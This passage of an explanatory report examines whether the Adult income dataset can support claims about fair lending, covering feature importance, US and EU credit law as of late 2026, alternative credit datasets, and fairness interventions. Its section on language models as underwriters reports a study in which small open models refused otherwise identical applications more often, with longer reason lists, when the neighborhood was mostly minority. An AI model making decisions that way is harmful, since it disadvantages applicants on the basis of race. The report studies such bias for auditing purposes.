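The five barred columns account for 28 percent of the total, and the two restricted ones for another 20 percent. Främling found the high value for marital status "difficult to explain." It may be high because the label often seems to record a couple's joint income.

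Främling also shuffled the values of one column at a time and measured how much the error rate changed. Marital status again ranked first, with a score of 10.0 percent, narrowly ahead of capital gain. Race, which the model barely used, scored 7.6 percent, so a score of 7.6 seems to mean no change in errors. If so, shuffling marital status raised the error rate by about a third. That may understate its importance, because the relationship column, left unshuffled, still showed who was married.

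This overlap helps explain why studies rank the columns differently, since importance can be divided in many ways between two columns that carry nearly the same information. The models also differ. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) reports that Shapley-based scores always put relationship first on Adult, while its own measure puts capital gain first. When the researchers divided the numeric columns more coarsely, marital status replaced relationship in the top three. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024), three of six ways of estimating Shapley values ranked age and capital gains highest for a neural network, and one gave more weight to marital status and relationship.

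Some rankings are unreliable. *A Statistical Approach to Adult Census Income Level Prediction* (2018) gives fnlwgt a score of 0.164, nearly as high as top-ranked age and well above relationship at 0.097 and marital status at 0.060. The scores come from an ensemble of decision trees, and the usual importance measure for trees gives higher scores to columns with many different values. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) showed this by adding a column of random numbers to Adult. The usual measure ranked that column third. After a correction, the random column scored close to zero, and fnlwgt fell from the top three to last place.

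Experiments that remove columns are consistent with Främling's results. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) kept only relationship, marital status, race, occupation, type of employer and the two education columns, and a neural network's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 84.4 percent. Age, hours, capital gains and capital losses therefore added little beyond what the other columns supplied, but a lender may not use three of the seven remaining columns.

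Deleting one barred column also tends to make a model rely more on another. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) left out marital status and found that the model used relationship instead. When relationship was removed too, part of the new model still acted as a weaker proxy for marital status. It picked out people of one sex who were 31 or younger and had no large capital loss. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 small random forests on random subsets of Adult's rows and columns, then compared the forests that had a given column with those that lacked it. The indicator for "Husband" widened the gap between men and women more than any other column. Weekly hours also widened it, but contributed a lot to accuracy.

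None of these experiments removes exactly the barred columns and reports how accurate the model still is. Anyone who uses Adult to support a claim about lending can run that test in minutes by training a well-tuned tree model once with every column and once without the five barred ones, then comparing both accuracies with the trivial rule's 76 percent. A third run that also leaves out hours and constrains age at 62 would come closest to what a lender could lawfully use.

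### Treatment, impact and the less discriminatory alternative

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means making a credit decision depend on a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. Deleting the barred columns addresses the most obvious form of disparate treatment but doesn't prevent disparate impact.

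Gillis and colleagues describe the three steps of an impact case. Suppose a lender scores applicants by occupation:

1. The person suing shows that the practice causes a disparity, for instance that women are refused more often because clerical workers get few points.
2. The lender shows a business justification, such as evidence that occupation predicts repayment.
3. The person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. This might be a model that uses payment history instead, predicts default equally well and refuses fewer women.

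Fairness interventions are most relevant to the third step. Fairlearn's tutorial, for example, is in effect a search for a less discriminatory alternative. A model with nearly the same error as the lender's and half the gap between groups would be useful evidence in court. But on Adult, the error is in predicting income, so a model found using that dataset is not evidence that a lender had an alternative.

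### Interventions that need the applicant's sex

The alternative must itself be lawful, which rules out some methods that do well on Adult. The most important factor is whether the finished system needs an applicant's sex as an input.

| Intervention | Uses sex to decide about an applicant |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | Yes |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Yes |
| Reject option | Yes, for uncertain cases |
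| Correlation Tuning | Yes, because changing the sex column affects only a model that uses it |
| FairMask | Uses an estimate of it |
| Reweighing and massaging | No, if sex is not a feature |
| Reductions approach | No, if sex is not a feature |

Separate cut-offs for men and women look unlawful on a plain reading of Regulation B, because they make the decision depend on sex, which is disparate treatment. The commentary adds that age is the only prohibited basis a scoring system may use as a variable. It also says disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate," so a wish to help women is unlikely to be a defense.

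Not all lawyers accept that using a protected attribute is always unlawful treatment. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in a 2020 article on measuring algorithmic fairness that a model may sometimes use race to decide how much weight to give other facts. If steady housing predicts an outcome well for one group and badly for another, ignoring race makes the model less accurate for both. This is a serious argument against a blanket ban, but it is weaker in lending than elsewhere because Regulation B bans the variable itself as well as discrimination in general. The argument also supports weighing evidence differently by group more than it supports setting a lower cut-off for one group.

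Age is the exception, because an American lender may favor applicants aged 62 or over in any system it uses to assess credit. It can therefore lawfully set a lower cut-off for them. Researchers who want to use Adult to test separate cut-offs that such a lender could adopt should use this age group.

Methods that use sex only in training are easier to defend, but they require the lender to know the sex of its past customers. Outside mortgages, it is usually not allowed to ask. The lender may collect this information to test its own compliance, but the commentary forbids using it to evaluate creditworthiness. It is unclear whether calculating training weights from it counts as evaluation. Tests on Adult don't reveal this difficulty because the dataset includes everyone's sex.

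A method that doesn't use the sex column can still conflict with lending rules. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model builds decision trees and adjusts them for fairness. On Adult, its tree split first on marital status, even without the relationship column. Its plan was to remove both columns and raise the predicted chances of a high income in branches that contained mostly women. Regulation B's commentary still treats neutral criteria as discrimination when they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. Because this includes advantaging people, a lender that raised predictions for the mostly female branches could be breaking the rule.

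### The law in December 2026

For decades Regulation B recognized an "effects test," under which a lender could break the law through a practice with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. President Trump denounced this kind of liability, known as disparate impact, in Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to the ABA Banking Journal, executive orders that year told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include it. The CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B in November 2025. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and on April 22, 2026, adopted the rule as proposed.

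The rule amending Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation now affirms that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule also restricted special purpose credit programs, which let lenders openly favor disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs, so they have lost the most direct lawful way to apply something like a separate cut-off.

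Two advocacy groups and two companies sued over the revised ECOA rule on May 27, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes both sides' readings of the statute. The Bureau argues that ECOA never mentions disparate impact and lacks the wording about effects found in other laws. The plaintiffs reply that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes is such wording and isn't limited to intentional acts. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* still contained the amended text in early December 2026.

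Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law, and a change to Regulation B cannot take away that right. But the Act does not list age or marital status as protected characteristics. A mortgage model that disadvantages unmarried women might face a claim about sex, while one that disadvantages unmarried people of both sexes equally would be harder to challenge.

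All fifty states also have laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, which Gillis and colleagues think could apply to discriminatory algorithms, though seven states exempt most lenders. A practice is typically unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A disparate impact case depends instead on differences between groups and on the available alternatives, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other. It is disputed whether unfairness includes discrimination. In 2023 a federal court struck down the CFPB's attempt to treat discrimination as unfair, and the Bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

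Outside mortgages, the federal change gives lenders less legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model, but the ban on using sex or race to produce one is as strict as before.

### Credit scoring in the European Union

A European lender would face different restrictions on Adult's columns. Simson and colleagues compared eight bodies of anti-discrimination law and found that only American fair lending law lists marital status. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists sex, so the "Husband" and "Wife" values, which reveal sex, would also be a problem in Europe.

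The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless they are used to detect fraud. Their developers must examine training data for bias and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned. An American survey from 1994 would not meet that standard for a European bank. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The date may therefore have changed, and the Act's current consolidated text gives the one that applies.

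## Choosing data for a claim about credit

Removing the columns that a lender is not allowed to use makes a test on Adult more realistic, but the model still predicts income. A claim about credit needs data about credit, and the right data depend on the claim.

Testing a claim that a method makes approvals more equal requires data on everyone who applied, what the lender decided, and each applicant's group. Testing a claim that a method makes fewer mistakes about people who would repay requires data on repayment, which lenders observe only for the people they approved. Testing a claim about prices requires the interest rate on each loan and what the borrower paid back, because a higher rate may only reflect higher risk. None of the public datasets that fairness researchers commonly use has all of this.

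### The public datasets compared

| Dataset | Source and date | Rows | Label | Protected attributes | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US survey, 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age | No credit outcome |
| German Credit | German regional bank, 1973–75 | 1,000 | Paid every installment on time | Age | Wrong code table; sex not recoverable |
| South German Credit | Same loans, corrected in 2019 | 1,000 | Same | Age | Small and very old |
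| Credit card clients | Taiwan, 2005 | 30,000 | Missed next month's payment | Sex, age, marital status | Existing customers only |
| FICO home equity | FICO, released 2018 | 7,000 used | Repayment of a credit line | None | No demographic columns |
| Give Me Some Credit | Kaggle contest, 2011 | 25,000 used | Serious late payment | Age | No sex or race |
| Mortgage disclosure records | US lenders, every year | About 10 million in 2023 | Lender's decision | Race, ethnicity, sex, age | No repayment |

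For the FICO and Kaggle data, the table gives the number of rows Cavus and Yardimci used, which is smaller than the number in the full datasets.

German Credit contains real bank loans, but its documentation is the worst of the group. As Fabris and colleagues explain, its creators included a higher share of bad loans than the bank had, so the 30 percent of borrowers with a bad label is not a default rate. A single column records both sex and marital status, and the original documentation assigns each of its values to men only or to women only. But Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that one value covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, so the column doesn't show the sex of these borrowers.

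The documentation also reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers appear to be German. Mislabeled codes don't affect a model's accuracy, but they change the meaning of a gap between groups. If Besse and colleagues' ratio of 0.77 for origin comes from this column, it has the two groups reversed.

Grömping's corrected version, South German Credit, repairs the code table but can't restore the missing information about sex. Researchers still use sex as a variable. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) sorts the old values into men and women. Popoola and Sheppard compare the sexes on German Credit, as do Gillis and colleagues. Popoola and Sheppard also date the data to the 1990s and explain one of their results by that decade's lending practices, although the bank made the loans some twenty years earlier.

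Age is still usable in the corrected version, but the dataset has only 1,000 rows. A test set of 300 would contain about 210 people who repaid. If they formed two equal groups and a model accepted 85 percent of them, chance alone could move the gap between the groups by about ten percentage points in either direction.

The Taiwanese data are much better in this respect. The same calculation for men and women, with 30 percent of the rows held back for testing, gives less than two points. The Fairlearn tutorial *Credit Loan Decisions* describes columns for sex, education, marital status and age, plus six months of bills, payments and late payments. About 60 percent of the customers are women. These customers already had cards, however, and a lender has no such payment history of its own for a new applicant. The data therefore suit a claim about managing existing accounts, such as raising or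 cutting credit limits, better than one about approvals.

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, released its home equity data for a contest on explaining models. The dataset has 23 features and no demographic columns, so Cavus and Yardimci divided people by whether their oldest account was at least 15 years old. Account age is an ordinary credit feature, so a gap between these groups is weak evidence of discrimination. The Give Me Some Credit dataset has an age column, which Cavus and Yardimci split at 35, but a split at 62 would match the age threshold in the American rule on credit scoring.

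For a claim about approvals, the best public data come from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which requires most American mortgage lenders to report their applications. The records include the applicant's income, details of the loan, the decision and, for refusals, reasons from a standard list. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 lenders refused conventional home-purchase loans to 16.6 percent of Black applicants, 12.0 percent of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0 percent of Asian applicants and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants.

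The choice of measure matters a lot when most people get a positive answer, as they did here. Black applicants were refused almost three times as often as white applicants. But if everyone whom lenders did not refuse counts as approved, the disparate impact ratio is 83.4 / 94.2, or 0.89, which is well above the four-fifths threshold that Adult falls far below. Gillis and colleagues mention a suggestion that the threshold for loans should be 0.90, which is just above this ratio.

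HMDA records contain almost nothing about repayment, and the public files leave out credit scores. A researcher using the public files therefore can't tell whether two applicants were equally risky. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of the confidential files for 2018 to 2021, which found that racial gaps remained after controlling for credit score, income, existing debts, and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

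### How interventions behave on credit data

Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 paper introducing equal opportunity used FICO scores and default rates for four racial groups as its main example. It compared the profit a lender would make under different fairness conditions. Equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit much less than demographic parity did. Accuracy on Adult can't measure this difference because the dataset contains no loans.

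In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) compared fairness interventions on seven credit datasets. They measured profit as well as the usual indicators of prediction quality, and scored every method on several fairness criteria instead of only the one it was designed for. They concluded that lenders could reduce unfairness to a reasonable level at a modest cost.

Cavus and Yardimci applied the same interventions to five datasets, so their results allow a direct comparison with Adult. The table shows the effect of reweighing on a logistic regression. Each figure is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates.

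| Dataset | Positive predictions, before and after | True positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.32 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 1.31 |
| Taiwan, by sex | 0.57 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.91 |
| FICO home equity, by length of credit history | 1.78 → 1.23 | 1.33 → 1.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit, by age | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| German Credit, by sex and marital status | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

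Reweighing moved the model towards demographic parity on all three datasets, but it moved the model away from equal opportunity on Adult and towards it on the Taiwanese and FICO data. Adult's model already had similar true positive rates for men and women, so predicting more high incomes for women pushed the ratio of women's rate to men's well past 1. On the other two datasets, the ratios of selection rates and true positive rates were both off in the same direction, so one correction improved both. Someone who had seen only Adult would wrongly conclude that a lender always has to choose between the two conditions.

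The comparison has weaknesses. With a random forest, reweighing made both ratios on the Taiwanese data slightly worse. A positive prediction on that data also seems to mean a missed payment, so a ratio closer to 1 doesn't always mean that the disadvantaged group gained.

A fairness intervention can help on Adult but do harm on credit data. Popoola and Sheppard used the reductions approach to aim for equalized odds on Adult, German Credit and HMDA records from 2024.

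| Equalized odds gap | No intervention | Reductions approach |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 12.4 points | 4.8 points |
| German Credit, by recorded sex | 21.0 points | 21.2 points |
| HMDA, white and non-white | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |

The gap on HMDA was tiny to begin with, and the intervention made it seven times as large. This result calls for caution because, even without the intervention, the model ranked the approved applicant above the refused one in 99.8 percent of pairs. Real lending decisions are rarely that predictable, so one of the columns may have revealed the outcome, for instance by being blank for refused applicants. In that case the true gap could be quite different. The example does at least show that an intervention can do little good when a model makes almost no mistakes.

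### Who pays when a gap closes

*Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020), from Microsoft and the consultancy EY, describes a test on more than 300,000 loan applications with 121 features each. About 8 percent of the borrowers defaulted. The researchers trained a gradient boosting model without the sex column, then used the reductions approach to equalise its errors.

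| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but rejected | 27% | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Would default, but approved | 37% | 31% | 32% | 33% |

Before the intervention, the model wrongly rejected men more often than women, whereas Adult would suggest that women were the group at a disadvantage. The intervention reduced the larger of the two gaps from 8 points to 1. The average of the two error rates stayed at 32 percent, so the model became fairer without becoming less accurate on the paper's own measure.

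The people in the table might not see the first row as an improvement. Most of the gain came from rejecting more women who would have repaid. Their rejection rate rose by five points, while the rate for men who would have repaid fell by only two. In return, fewer women received loans on which they would have defaulted. Separate cut-offs for men and women gave a similar result.

The claim about cost also depends on the researchers' assumption that an approved loan that ends in default costs 11.5 times as much as refusing a good loan. They considered this ratio realistic, but they chose it partly because it matches the ratio of good to bad borrowers in the data, which makes the two error rates count equally. A lender with different costs would get a different answer. The model also used features related to age and marital status, which an American lender would have to review or remove.

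### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can train many models and pick one with a small gap in approval rates between groups, instead of changing a single model. Gillis and colleagues did this on Adult, German Credit and HMDA records from Boston. They varied the features and settings of five types of model, added versions with fairness interventions, and kept 250 to 464 reasonably accurate models for each dataset. They compared approval rates by race on Adult and HMDA, and by sex on German Credit.

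On Adult, one alternative that stayed within 1 percent of the original model's accuracy reduced the gap by only 0.75 percent. On German Credit, some models almost eliminated the gap but lost 4.5 percent of accuracy. On the mortgage data, one alternative was both more accurate and fairer than the original model.

The experiments started from different models, so the HMDA result, which looks favorable for mortgage lenders, is hard to compare with the others. For Adult and German Credit, the researchers began with the most accurate model they had found, so alternatives could at best match its accuracy. For HMDA, they deliberately began with a model that others could beat. They argue that this is more realistic because a lender that looks only for accuracy is unlikely to find the best possible combination of accuracy and fairness. If they are right, the usual experiment on Adult overstates how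 much accuracy a lender would lose by making its model fairer, because it compares each intervention with a better-tuned model than the lender would probably have.

Some lenders run such searches on a much larger scale. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with people who work on fair lending programs. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Others searched less thoroughly, and participants complained that regulators had never said how to test for disparities. Gillis and colleagues mention that lenders may instead accept an alternative if the difference in performance could be due to chance, or if it still beats the lender's previous model.

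The result of such a search depends on the fairness measure. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Adult, a search with a two-point tolerance would select adversarial training for its small demographic parity gap, even though it had the largest equal opportunity gap of all the methods.

### What a lender's own records reveal about prices

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on prices. An American online lending platform gave the researchers records of 79,251 personal loans from 2019, including all the information its model used and every monthly payment. The platform approves loans and sets interest rates automatically, without using race or sex.

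The researchers compared the lender's returns, after defaults, on loans to men and to women. If the lender charged everyone according to their true risk, the two returns should be about the same. A higher return from women would mean that they paid too much for the risk they posed.

| Group | Yearly return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% |
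| Black borrowers | 7.7% |

The lender earned lower returns on loans to men and to Black borrowers, so women were overcharged relative to men, and Black borrowers paid less than their risk would justify. The lender's policy of aiming for higher returns on riskier loans can't explain these lower returns, because its targets for men and Black borrowers were among the highest.

Coots and colleagues trace the differences to errors in predicting risk. The platform would not share its risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same features. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding sex and race to the model corrected both errors, but a lender that did so would break the law. The correction would also raise interest rates for Black borrowers, so few people would call it a fairness intervention.

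Women here were better borrowers than the model predicted, and a more accurate model would have helped them. The problem on Adult is different, because fairness methods predict more high incomes for women even though fewer women than men have them.

The researchers have good reason to compare returns rather than just default rates, because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender applies one standard to everybody. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk exactly and approves all applicants with less than a 10 percent chance of default. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2 percent and most in another have a risk of 8 percent, the second group will default about four times as often. The study still covers only one lender and only people who received a loan, so it can't show whether the platform refused the right applicants.

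### Language models as underwriters

Agarwal and colleagues used HMDA records to test whether language models would treat the same applicant differently in a different neighborhood. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five states. They then copied each application, replacing the area's figures with those of a mostly white area that was in the same metropolitan region and had a similar income relative to that region. Only the two lines giving the area's relative income and its share of minority residents changed. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

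Four small open models then approved or refused each version. The last column counts the combinations of state and racial group, out of 15, in which the model refused the minority-area version significantly more often.

| Model | Example of a large gap in refusals | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% against 34.0%, Hispanic areas in New York | 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 50.4% against 37.3%, Hispanic areas in New York | 13 |
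| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% against 62.5%, Black areas in New York | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% against 47.5%, Black areas in Illinois | 2 |

The reasons for refusal also differed. Even Mistral, which made nearly the same decisions for both versions, gave significantly more reasons for the minority-area version in 12 of the 15 combinations. An applicant who receives a longer list has more to fix before applying again. Telling the models to ignore the neighborhood did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

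Neither finding could have come from Adult, because it has no neighborhood column and doesn't record reasons for decisions. The paired design also removes the difference in base rates that complicates every test of language models on Adult, because the same person appears on both sides of the comparison.

The size of the gaps is less informative about actual lending. The models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The prompt stated the share of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out. Real lenders had also refused every one of these applications, so the refusal rates don't apply to ordinary applicants. The study is good evidence that these models use a neighborhood's racial makeup when given it, and that an audit should look at reasons as well as decisions.

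### Why good data are scarce

A lender has little reason to publish its repayment records, which are valuable to competitors and could be used against it in court. Coots and colleagues had unusually good access but still did not get the platform's risk scores. The loan data that Microsoft and EY used are not public. American rules limit when lenders can ask about race and sex outside mortgages, so even a lender that wanted to publish a complete dataset would usually not have one. Researchers fill these gaps with inferred race and sex, artificial data and simulations, each of which adds its own error.

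Coots and colleagues' platform inferred race from surnames and addresses, a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and sex from first names. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Mistakes mix the groups together and usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. If a quarter of the people whom the method labels Black are white, and 5 percent of those it labels white are Black, the measured rates are

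0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65 percent, and 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79 percent.

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. But the error can also widen the gap, because addresses are related to credit as well as race. If the method mistakes Black applicants in mostly white areas for white people, and they have better credit than average, the people it still labels Black will appear to have worse credit than Black applicants really do. Coots and colleagues repeated their analysis with each person assigned to the most likely group and got similar results. That is reassuring about the calculation, but both versions rely on the same names and addresses.

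Artificial data can misrepresent which group a model disadvantages. The loan data in the Microsoft and EY study are private, so Fairlearn's tutorial imitates them by adding an invented interest rate column to the Taiwanese card data. In the original study, men who would repay were rejected more often than women who would, but in the tutorial both error rates are higher for women. The invented column is also the model's most important feature. Success on these data shows that a method can remove a disparity that the tutorial introduced.

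The creator of a simulation knows every applicant's true creditworthiness, including that of people whom a lender would refuse, but the results depend on the creator's assumptions. Popoola and Sheppard generated 10,000 artificial applicants whose creditworthiness depended only on financial features, and they made these features independent of group membership, so both groups were equally creditworthy on average. This tests cleanly whether a method removes the influence of irrelevant columns, but it leaves out the hardest question in real lending, which is what to do when the groups differ in how often they repay.

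### A worked choice: fairer card approvals

Suppose a team wants to claim that its new training method makes credit card approvals fairer to women. Its only experiment so far is on Adult, where the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions fell from 18 percentage points to 5.

The team can use Adult to show that the method runs and can close a large gap, and to compare it with older methods on the same rows. They could also hide some of the labels to simulate the selective labels problem. None of this would show that more women would get credit cards, that those women would repay, or even that women are the group that needs help. ACSIncome would give the team newer data, but those data are also about income.

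The team should use the Taiwanese dataset next because it records sex and actual missed payments, and has enough rows to detect a gap of a few points. The team should define a positive prediction as a payment made, check which sex does better before any intervention, and try several cut-offs. Among people who would pay, it should report how many women and how many men gain or lose an approval. It should also report what each mistake costs the lender. A good result would support a claim about predicting missed payments among people who already have cards.

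HMDA records would be the better choice if the claim were about race or about approvals in general. They would show whether the method's decisions are more equal than those of past lenders. However, they cover only mortgages and would not provide evidence that the extra borrowers would repay. German Credit would add nothing here because the claim is about sex.

To support a claim about fairer card approvals, a team needs a card company's own applications, including the ones it refused. The company probably has no record of applicants' sex, so the team would have to infer it from first names and state how much wrong guesses could change the result. To learn about the people it normally refuses, the company could approve a small random sample of them with low credit limits. This would cost money, and some of those customers would end up with debts they couldn't pay, so the sample should be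 no larger than the test requires. Until the team has such data, it can claim fairer income classification or fairer prediction of missed payments, but not fairer card approvals.
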